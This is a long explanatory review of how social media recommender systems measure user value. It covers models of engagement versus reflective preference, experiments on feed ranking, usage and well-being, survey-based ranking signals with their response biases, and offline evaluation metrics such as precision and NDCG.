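Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy could make them worse off by maximising engagement. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

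The model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes.
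- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, and each item brings an average net gain of v − W. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or ten items if there is a 10% chance after each item that the reflective self has had enough.

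The user may not leave at that point. As long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self, the session continues, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. The reflective self gains nothing from these and loses W on each of them. Adding the two phases together gives:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 2, q is 0.9 and p is 0. The session lasts 10 items and is worth 10 to the user. The table compares this feed with two possible replacements.

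| Feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 14 |

An A/B test of either replacement would show 40% longer sessions, even though one lowers the user's utility by 4 units and the other raises it by 4. Recording more sessions would not help distinguish them, because average session length is the same for both.

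### Why the heaviest users might suddenly quit

The reflective self also opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile, so making the feed harder to put down lengthens sessions only up to a point. With the other numbers unchanged, a p of 0.9 gives sessions of 19 items worth only 1 to the user. When p reaches about 0.909, sessions last 20 items and are worth nothing. Beyond that point the user expects to lose by opening the app and stops using it, so session length drops from 20 to 0.

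Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user left. They connect this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts. They say these people are often among the heaviest users, but offer no data on how common this is. Real users would presumably reach the limit at different points, so the company might notice only a slow loss of users.

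In the model, retention reflects a decision by the reflective self, whereas session length mixes the decisions of both selves. But the decision to return is yes or no, and a user returns whether a visit is worth 10, 6 or 1. Switching to the feed that is harder to put down would therefore cut the value by 40% without affecting retention.

These predictions rest on strong simplifications. The model assumes that each item is drawn independently from the same pool and that the feed does not adapt during the session, although real feeds do. It leaves out habit, so yesterday's viewing has no effect on today's. It also assumes that users can predict roughly how worthwhile a visit will be. Someone who opens the app every night for five minutes, and is surprised each time to be there an hour later, would not quit when the model predicts. The assumption that interest ends at random matters less, because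 users behaved in much the same way when Kleinberg and colleagues worked through a version in which interest fades steadily.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Some increases in p are good for users, because an item can be both hard to put down and good. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.1. Starting from the original feed, session length and utility both rise until p is about 0.68, when a session lasts 12 items and has a utility of 14.7. After that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at nearly 30 items. A company that kept raising p this way would be right to follow engagement at first and wrong later, and it couldn't tell from session lengths where the change happened.

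Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self has no influence. Someone who wants to fix a tap might watch one short, clear video or a long series that gets to the point slowly. If the series has a q of 0.95 and a v of 1.3, the session lasts 20 items and is worth 6. The original feed, with half as many items, was worth 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it either has a higher p or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

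Engagement is therefore a good guide to what users value if nothing in the catalogue is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. A company cannot tell from its logs whether either condition holds, but it can ask a sample of users. If they say they wanted to watch 10 items and the log shows they watched 14, the 4 extra items imply a p of 0.8. The company could also check whether changes that increase engagement tend to raise or lower reported satisfaction. Reducing unwanted use is a poor goal on its own, because it would be fully met if people never opened the app.

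### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not whether they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested for such a divergence on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States, who each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

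Twitter had already found in its own A/B tests that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site, but participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the engagement-based feed would be rated higher than about 52% of the chronological tweets, where 50% would mean no difference. For political tweets, the engagement-based feed's ratings were 0.18 SD lower, so its average tweet would be rated higher than only about 43% of the chronological ones. These percentages are approximate because the ratings had just three levels.

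Anger may explain part of the political result. Political tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.75 SD) and also made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all tweets, the engagement-based feed showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

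The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They considered about twenty tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally scroll. The study covers a single period, and Twitter has since changed its name, its ranking and much else. The study also compares engagement only with users' stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison with a chronological feed. Ranking influences which accounts people follow, so it gradually changes the chronological feed too. A later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, shows that this can happen within weeks.

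### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed engaged slightly less, but that difference could have been chance.

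Neither switch significantly changed well-being, so the experiment did not show that the extra engagement helped or harmed people. However, only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and the published figures for that group imply a range from roughly 0.04 SD better to 0.10 SD worse. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on well-being, but not an effect of the size researchers have found when people leave Facebook altogether.

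Users who switched to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of similar users who had never switched. Their views on several political questions became more conservative too. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through it. Finding no change after turning off a ranking therefore doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect.

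### Time that people wish they had not spent

Both of these studies compare one feed with another. Other experiments measure the total time people spend and how much of it they would choose in advance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US adults, who installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

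The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of the original use was habit. Habit is not necessarily bad for people, since someone may return to an app because they have learned to get more out of it.

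Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no reward for using it. Of these, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, presumably because they expected to struggle without it.

The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use social media 31% less on average, or 48 fewer minutes a day. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

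In the earlier example of a feed that is hard to put down, 4 of the 14 items (29%) were unwanted, but the session was still worth 6. People can also overuse real platforms and still benefit overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users.

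The 31% estimate comes from volunteers studied during the pandemic, before short videos dominated many feeds. Participants also had help choosing limits that matched their goals, so the tool would probably have had a smaller effect on its own. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population raised the estimate. The first paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), also reports that people seem partly unaware of their self-control problems. That weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' prediction of sudden quitting, which depends on users foreseeing the time they will waste.

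### Well-being when people use less

If people feel better after using a platform less, whatever they did instead was probably better for them. In the 2018 experiment already mentioned, giving up Facebook for four weeks before the US election raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 SD. A later experiment that also covered Instagram found a gain of about 0.05 SD. The payments in the digital addiction experiment also raised well-being by 0.09 SD, which Allcott and colleagues put at 25–40% of the effect of interventions such as self-help therapy and individual therapy. Most of that gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly, so an evaluator who measured only life satisfaction would have found no significant effect.

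Asking people to cut down has been less successful. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four experiments by Bradley and colleagues, due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30 who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. The researchers asked some to limit their use for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day, and found no meaningful improvement in well-being compared with those who carried on as usual.

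Of 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data, only 10% stayed under the limit of 30 minutes a day for even one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those asked to cut back did not meet the target on any of the 21 days, and their use was not significantly lower than the control group's. These experiments are good evidence that asking young adults to use less has little effect on those who are not especially keen to change, but they show almost nothing about what would happen if such people used less.

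The failure to cut down is ambiguous in the same way as a long session. Some participants may have wanted to stop and been unable to, while others may have decided they would rather keep talking to their friends.

Other recent results are mixed. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review of studies which found that giving up social media entirely made people feel neither better nor worse. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety felt less lonely when limited to an hour a day. The average effect of using less seems to be small, whether good or bad, and may depend on who is cutting down.

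It is hard to judge a ranking from these findings. Leaving Facebook removes much more than its ranking, and it also changes the time people spend there by far more than ranking B does. Cutting 56 minutes a day raised well-being by 0.09 SD. If the effect were proportional, the 4 minutes that ranking B adds would lower well-being by about 0.006 SD, and a standard experiment would need nearly 400,000 survey responses in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. A company could make many such changes, each too small to detect in a well-being survey.

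### Apps that their own users would pay to remove

Even a calm, well-informed decision to keep using an app may not show that the app is good for the user. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them they might receive a real offer to deactivate at a randomly chosen price, but only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it. The figures are averages for current users of each app.

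| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, when the other participants are also asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user in its sample by the usual measure, which is how much someone would need to be paid to give up the app while everyone else keeps it. But the average user would also pay $24 to lose the app if everyone else on campus lost it too. Among users who wanted this but still kept the app, the most common reason was fear of missing out, and 76% of those on Instagram gave it as their main reason. The paper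 calls such a product a trap because people feel pressure to use it when others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. It argues that standard estimates of consumer benefit miss this because they take everyone else's use as given. The same objection applies to estimates that value a platform at billions of dollars a year based on what each user would individually need to be paid to give it up.

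In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, other people's use lowers W, because an evening away from the app is less pleasant when all your friends are on it. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, the value of the session on the hard-to-put-down feed, relative to doing something else, rises from 6 to 13. The videos are the same, and the user is worse off overall because the rest of the evening is worth half as much. Retention would look better than before. An ordinary A/B test would also miss the problem, because it changes the app for some users while their friends keep using it as before.

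The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average user would pay only $6 and fewer than half would pay anything. The answers also depend on how the researchers asked. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok's users would be better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the payment measure gave the lower figure, 46%, while 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the difference between the two measures may reflect the difference between losing an app for a month at one university and losing it everywhere for good. All the participants were college students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated in one place, and older users might feel much less pressure to join in.

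## Measuring value by asking users

Behaviour alone can't distinguish the twenty minutes Maya is glad she spent from the twenty Tom regrets, so many platforms ask users directly. An item-level survey is a question about one post or video, such as "Was this video worth your time?", usually shown just after the user has seen it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues reported on already used such surveys.

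### From a few answers to a score for every video

The video app would first show a question after each video in a small random sample. It might count answers of 4 or 5 out of 5 as "yes" and the rest as "no". Engineers would then train a model to predict the answer from what the app knows about the user and the video, including its existing predictions of likes and watch time. For every video the app might show Tom, the model would estimate the probability that he would say yes. Jonathan Stray, who helped write the workshop report, pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this uses the same technology as predicting whether someone will click.

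The app needs a model because survey answers are very rare. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, surveys appear on about 0.5% of video views and users respond to fewer than 2% of them (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer fewer than four times a year.

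The app can add the predicted survey answer to its ranking formula, alongside the predictions of likes and replies. It can also use the survey to evaluate a ranking, by asking users on A and B the same question. This evaluation should use new answers, not the model's predictions. Suppose ten videos would each satisfy half of their viewers, but the model's estimates range from 30% to 70%. A ranking based on those estimates will show the video scored at 70%, and half of its viewers will still be dissatisfied.

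### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't respond, converts them to yes or no, and uses them to train a small model that builds on the predictions of its main ranking model. Videos with a high predicted score get a modest boost, and those with a low score move down. The model also influences which videos the system considers for ranking.

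Meta previously inferred people's interests with rules of thumb. It has published the accuracy, precision and recall of both those rules and the newer method, and these figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos counted as a match. The table converts the figures to counts per 1,000 videos.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
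| Videos wrongly called a match | 191 | 151 |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The old rules were slightly less accurate than a program that labeled every video "no match", which would have been correct about 61% of the time. The survey model is clearly better, although more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not.

Meta then ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, but Meta gives no figure. If the ratings came from the same question, as seems likely, the test shows that the new ranking gives people more videos they say match their interests. Tom might sincerely say that his midnight clips match his interests "a great deal", but nobody has asked him whether he wanted to be watching at that hour.

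### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely". They compared this measure, which they also call Retentive Relevance, with two existing questions on a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

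To find out which survey answers predicted whether people came back, the researchers trained a model on each user's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, their demographics, and the video itself. In 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the user would return the next day. The researchers then added each survey's answers to the model in turn.

| Survey added | Answers collected | Accuracy |
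|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Retentive Relevance | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only Retentive Relevance made a significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for users with little history on the platform. These results rely on people's real answers, which the company has for almost none of its users on a given day, so it has to predict the answers to rank videos.

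The researchers built a model to predict users' answers, leaving out neutral ones because including them made the predictions worse. The system boosts a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76% and moves it down if the chance is below 38%. They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosts would be correct. For the lower threshold, they aimed for only 60%, so about two in five of the videos moved down would be ones the user wanted more of.

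In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. At that rate, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The published results don't include survey answers, so they don't show whether people were more likely to say they would come back for similar posts.

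### What platforms knew in 2024, and what they have published since

One platform at the 2024 workshop said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others. For example, it might work better for cats than for politics, or the reverse.

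Participants from multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, but several companies have since published some.

One of them is TikTok. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok asks some users whether they liked a recent video and others whether it was suitable for the platform. Users who say it was unsuitable can choose a reason, such as violence, hate or sexually suggestive content. TikTok's retention figure in the table comes from an upgrade to a survey model, so it does not measure the full effect of using surveys.

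| Study | Test | Change in survey answers | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 days, in two parts of Kuaishou's service | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | Up 0.04% |
| Yu and colleagues | Upgrade to TikTok's survey model | "Inappropriate" down 0.6% | Up 0.01% |
| Meta | More than 10 million Facebook users | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Up, no figure given |
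| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days on a large social media platform | Not reported | Sessions up 0.03% |

There is now better evidence that a platform can give weight to surveys without losing users. But the companies' own staff ran all of these tests, and companies have little reason to publish failures. The predicted survey answers were also only one input among many in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if a platform put survey answers ahead of engagement when the two conflicted.

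Platforms also run user-level surveys, which ask about the service as a whole or about the person's life. These can reveal problems that software misses, such as harassment that only the victim would recognise from the context, but their results change far less when the ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change intended to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found that their general well-being was no different from that of a group that had gone without the change for six months. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. One workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can measurably reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but it will struggle to show that this made the teenagers happier.

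### How the wording changes the answer

Participants in the workshop had often found that asking users whether a post angered them gave different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. Results also differed between asking users whether they liked a post and asking whether it was "good for the world". Someone may enjoy a cruel joke and still think the world would be better without it. Evaluators therefore need different questions to measure what is good for the user and what is good for everyone else.

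A question can also set too low a bar. Several participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" did little to separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies can word survey questions to get a result they already want. Platforms have tested different questions to find ones whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality, and Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. When a company chooses a question this way, the agreement between the survey and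 its other measures is not independent evidence for either.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found, in a large dataset from a commercial recommender, that people are more likely to answer a satisfaction survey when they are satisfied. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which gives each answer more weight the less likely that person was to respond.

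Suppose the video app sends 10,000 surveys to talkative users, who respond 10% of the time, and 10,000 to quiet users, who respond 1% of the time. If 800 of the 1,000 talkative respondents and 50 of the 100 quiet respondents are satisfied, the raw satisfaction rate is 850 out of 1,100, or 77%. Weighting each talkative user's answer by 10 and each quiet user's by 100 gives the two groups equal influence and lowers the estimate to 65%.

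That figure is correct only if the quiet users who answered were as satisfied, on average, as those who didn't. If satisfied quiet users were twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, only a third of the quiet group was satisfied, and the true overall figure is 57%. The weights can't correct this because they are based on what the company knows about users, not on how those users felt about the video.

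Yu and colleagues tested this kind of weighting at TikTok on the quarter of cases where the user was least likely to respond. The model's ROC AUC for predicting answers to the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.855. But they could check the predictions only against answers this group gave, and some users never answer. They also say they have not yet found a way to handle people who tap answers at random.

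*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that randomly assigning users to ranking A or B doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking may affect who responds. Imagine that 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied under A and 500 of 1,000 under B. Under A, everyone has a 10% chance of answering, so the survey finds 60% satisfied. Under B, satisfied users still answer at 10%, but dissatisfied users are so fed up that only 5% of them answer. The survey then receives 50 satisfied answers and 25 dissatisfied ones, and B appears to be ahead with 67%.

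Answering a survey may change what people do next. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016) estimated that customers' purchase rates fell by more than 17% after they completed one. The same model showed a 15% rise when it did not correct for which customers the firm had surveyed and which had replied. An evaluator comparing two recommenders should therefore survey both groups of users equally often, and also check the behaviour of some users who received no survey.

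The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it collects no answers about videos that people swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys whether or not the user had skipped the video. This approach includes the worst recommendations, but it also asks some users about a video they barely saw.

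### When a 4 means different things

Maya gives a 5 to anything she enjoys, while Tom saves 5 for the best video of the month and gives most things he likes a 3. If the app counts only 4 and 5 as "yes", it will record most of the videos Tom likes as "no". Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because people in one country may give top ratings more freely than people in another, and "a great deal" may be a stronger phrase in translation.

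Some users rate more generously than others. This matters little for the average result of an A/B test, because random assignment puts similar numbers of generous and strict raters in each group. It matters much more when an evaluator compares groups of users to see who is badly served, or when a model learns from generous and strict raters' answers together.

The natural remedy is to compare each person's answers only with that person's other answers. Tom's 3 would then count as a good score. But this requires several answers per person, and Yu and colleagues had too few to check whether their model ranked videos correctly for individual users. They used likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead, which are the kind of behavioural data the survey was supposed to improve on.

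Turning the scale into yes or no also discards information. If ranking B raised Tom's ratings from 1 to 3, the app would record no change.

### Inferring value from "See less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) developed a method that relies on feedback users give unprompted. They treated whether an item was valuable to the user as a hidden variable, and everything the user did with the item as evidence about it. To connect the hidden variable to the data, they chose an anchor, an explicit signal whose meaning they were confident about. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

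A simplified version of the method for the video app shows how this works. Suppose users flag 1% of all videos with a similar button, never flag a video they value, and don't value half of what they see. They must then be flagging 2% of the videos they don't value. For any group of videos,

Flag rate = share not valued × 2%

Users flag 0.6% of the videos they click on, so they don't value 30% of the videos they click on. They flag 0.1% of the videos they share, so they don't value 5% of the videos they share. Engineers can use these rates to work out how much better a share is than a click as evidence of value, instead of guessing the weights.

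But the 50% starting figure was an assumption. The next table shows the results if users don't value 80% of what they see, which means they flag 1.25% of it.

| Videos | Flag rate | Not valued, if half of all videos are not | Not valued, if 80% are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 50% | 80% |
| Clicked | 0.6% | 30% | 48% |
| Shared | 0.1% | 5% | 8% |

Shares still rank above clicks. Milli and colleagues argue that the starting figure matters little because it only rescales the results. That is a good defence if the goal is to rank videos, but an evaluator can't use the method to determine what fraction of clicks were worthless.

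The example also assumes that people who share videos flag unwanted ones as readily as everyone else. They may flag less often, because it is a little embarrassing to flag a video you have just sent to your friends. If sharers flag only 1% of the videos they don't value, half the usual rate, the 5% becomes 10% with no change in the log.

A user who never flags anything has a flag rate of zero, so the formula implies that they value everything they see. This applies to most users, since at most a few percent touch the controls on a typical platform. If Tom has never noticed the button, the formula will treat all his midnight viewing as valuable to him.

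### The assumptions behind the anchor, and the Twitter trial

The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. It carries information about value whatever else the user has done. Among people who clicked on an item, for example, the chance of a flag must still depend on whether they valued it.
2. It doesn't influence the other recorded behaviours. This is plausible if flagging is usually the last thing someone does with an item.
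3. Once someone has flagged an item, knowing what led up to the flag, such as whether they opened the item first, adds nothing to the estimate of its value.

Engineers also have to specify which behaviours affect which others. The example leaves out the effect of sharing on flagging, so the reluctant sharers cause an error.

Milli and colleagues applied the method to notifications that recommended tweets, using three days of data from Twitter. Their simplest model treated all behaviours as independent once value was known, and most of the probabilities it produced were negative, which is impossible. A second model accounted for users having to open a tweet before they can take actions such as replying. It estimated that only 32% of the notifications people clicked on were valuable, compared with 50% overall. The researchers realised that people often click on a notification to see what it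 is before deciding to flag it. When they added this dependence to the model, the estimate for clicks rose to 65%. The estimates were 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

The final model can also account for combinations of behaviours, which a simple weighted sum cannot. Spending a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen implied a 91% chance of value. Spending a long time there after a click from inside the app implied only a 64% chance, presumably because the user was already there for other reasons.

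These estimates look plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are right, since the researchers had revised the model because earlier versions gave implausible ones. Some of the inputs were also crude. To estimate how value affects clicking and opening, the researchers compared notifications chosen by the algorithm with notifications sent at random, and assumed that none of the random ones had any value. Lingering on a tweet for more than 12 seconds implied a 95% chance of value, although Brown's examples showed that people can linger for other reasons.

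### Testing whether a measure captures what it is meant to

One kind of evidence that a measure is valid is convergent validity, which means that it agrees with other measures of the same thing. People's average scores for Retentive Relevance correlated at 0.63 with their scores for "worth your time" and at 0.58 with their scores for matching interests. Bakhshi and colleagues take this to show that the questions are related but not redundant. An earlier version of the paper (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave confidence intervals that did not contain these correlations, an error that the final version corrects.

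A measure has discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things. Users' answers about returning had little statistical overlap with likes, watch time and other engagement signals, so they added information those signals lacked. The answers were closer to "worth your time" for videos about learning or DIY, and to matching interests for videos about celebrities or fashion.

People's habits with rating scales could partly explain both results. Someone who ticks the top box on every survey raises the correlation between surveys, whatever they thought of the videos, and this habit may have little to do with what they click on. Comparing different videos rated by the same person would remove this explanation, if the company could collect enough answers.

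At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues tested the convergent validity of a satisfaction survey by comparing its answers with behaviour. People engaged more than average with videos they said they were satisfied with, and less than average with those they were dissatisfied with. This suggests that they were not answering at random. But the researchers introduced the survey because behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction. The survey would be justified by the cases where it disagrees with behaviour, yet those cases count as evidence against it in this test.

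It also helps to ask people what they think a question means. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight Americans talk through their answers, and seven of them reliably distinguished the question about returning from the other two. Eight interviews can catch a confusing phrase, but not one that misleads people in only some of the 18 countries. Milli and colleagues similarly advise against assuming that people value every tweet they mark as a favourite, since some do it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They would also judge a measure by its consequences, so that a platform should revise a measure if more users complain or quit after it is used for ranking.

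### Why coming back is a poor test of value

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts a later outcome that it should predict. Retentive Relevance has predictive validity for whether users return the next day, which is useful to a company that wants to know who will return. Whether it also measures value depends on whether people return to things that are good for them.

Tom comes back every night, so he could truthfully say that he is "very likely" to return for more clips like the ones he watched. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, people return whether a visit is worth 10 to them or only 1. If retention can be high even when value is low, a good measure of value will sometimes fail to predict retention. "Worth your time" did not improve the forecasts, but that is no evidence that it is a worse measure of value, and it may be a better one.

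The answer may also depend more on the user than on the video. A devoted user is likely to return no matter what they have just watched, and will probably say so. The model's data on past activity should account for much of this, but it has little such data on new or occasional users, for whom the survey most improved one of the two performance measures. To show that the answers reflect the recommendation, the researchers would need to vary the video at random and test whether better-rated videos make similar users more likely to return.

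Bakhshi and colleagues subtitle their paper "Capturing Long-Term User Value", but acknowledge that a next-day forecast and a 14-day experiment do not establish longer-run effects on user value. Li and colleagues are less cautious. They begin by arguing that watch time is only a proxy for satisfaction, but later take increases of about 0.5% in watch time and 0.4% in time spent in the app, over seven days, as a sign of "sustained user value".

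A better test would use an outcome that follows from the chosen standard. If the standard is what people endorse on reflection, the app could ask a sample of users each Sunday which of the week's videos they were glad to have watched, then check which of the questions asked at the time of viewing best predicted their answers. This would be slow, and people forget most of what they scroll past. But a question that predicted regret would be worth keeping even if it did not predict whether users would return to the app.

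## Estimating performance from past logs

Few users answer surveys, but the log contains every view, so engineers can use offline evaluation to compare many rankings with few resources. Offline evaluation is the dominant method in research, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a review of the field. Few researchers have access to a live platform, but they can repeat each other's experiments on shared datasets.

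### Scoring a ranking against hidden choices

The usual offline test checks how high a model ranks views that engineers have hidden from it.

Precision at k is the share of the top k items that the user chose in the hidden data. Suppose the engineers hide three videos that Tom watched, and a model puts two of them in its top five. Its precision at 5 is 2/5, or 40%, wherever those two videos appear in the top five.

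Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also accounts for position. A hidden choice at position i scores 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.39 for fifth. Engineers add up the points and divide by the highest possible total. For Tom, the highest possible total is 2.13, which a model would reach by putting his three videos in the first three places.

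| Model | Positions of Tom's hidden videos in the top five | Precision at 5 | NDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 4 | 40% | 1.43/2.13 = 0.67 |
| Second | 4 and 5 | 40% | 0.82/2.13 = 0.38 |

Averaging these scores over all users gives one figure for each model.

### Videos that nobody had a chance to choose

Both scores count a video as a mistake if the user did not watch it, even if the old ranking never showed it to them. If a new model filled the top of Maya's list with excellent guitar lessons that ranking A never showed her, it would score zero. A model that imitates A would do well, because the hidden views came from A's lists. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt give the example of MovieLens in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). MovieLens recommends films by finding patterns in many members' ratings, so its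 public datasets probably favour models that work the same way.

A longer log doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps depend on what the system showed and on what users chose to respond to.

Parajuli and colleagues tested how much this matters, using two datasets that combine ordinary logs with a much fuller record of some users' reactions. In the MovieLens data, 51 members rated how much they wanted to watch each film in a pool drawn from several algorithms' recommendations. In KuaiRec, a dataset from Kuaishou, the fuller record covers 1,411 users' viewing of nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers scored about 100 versions of various models on each dataset, first with the ordinary logs and then with the fuller record.

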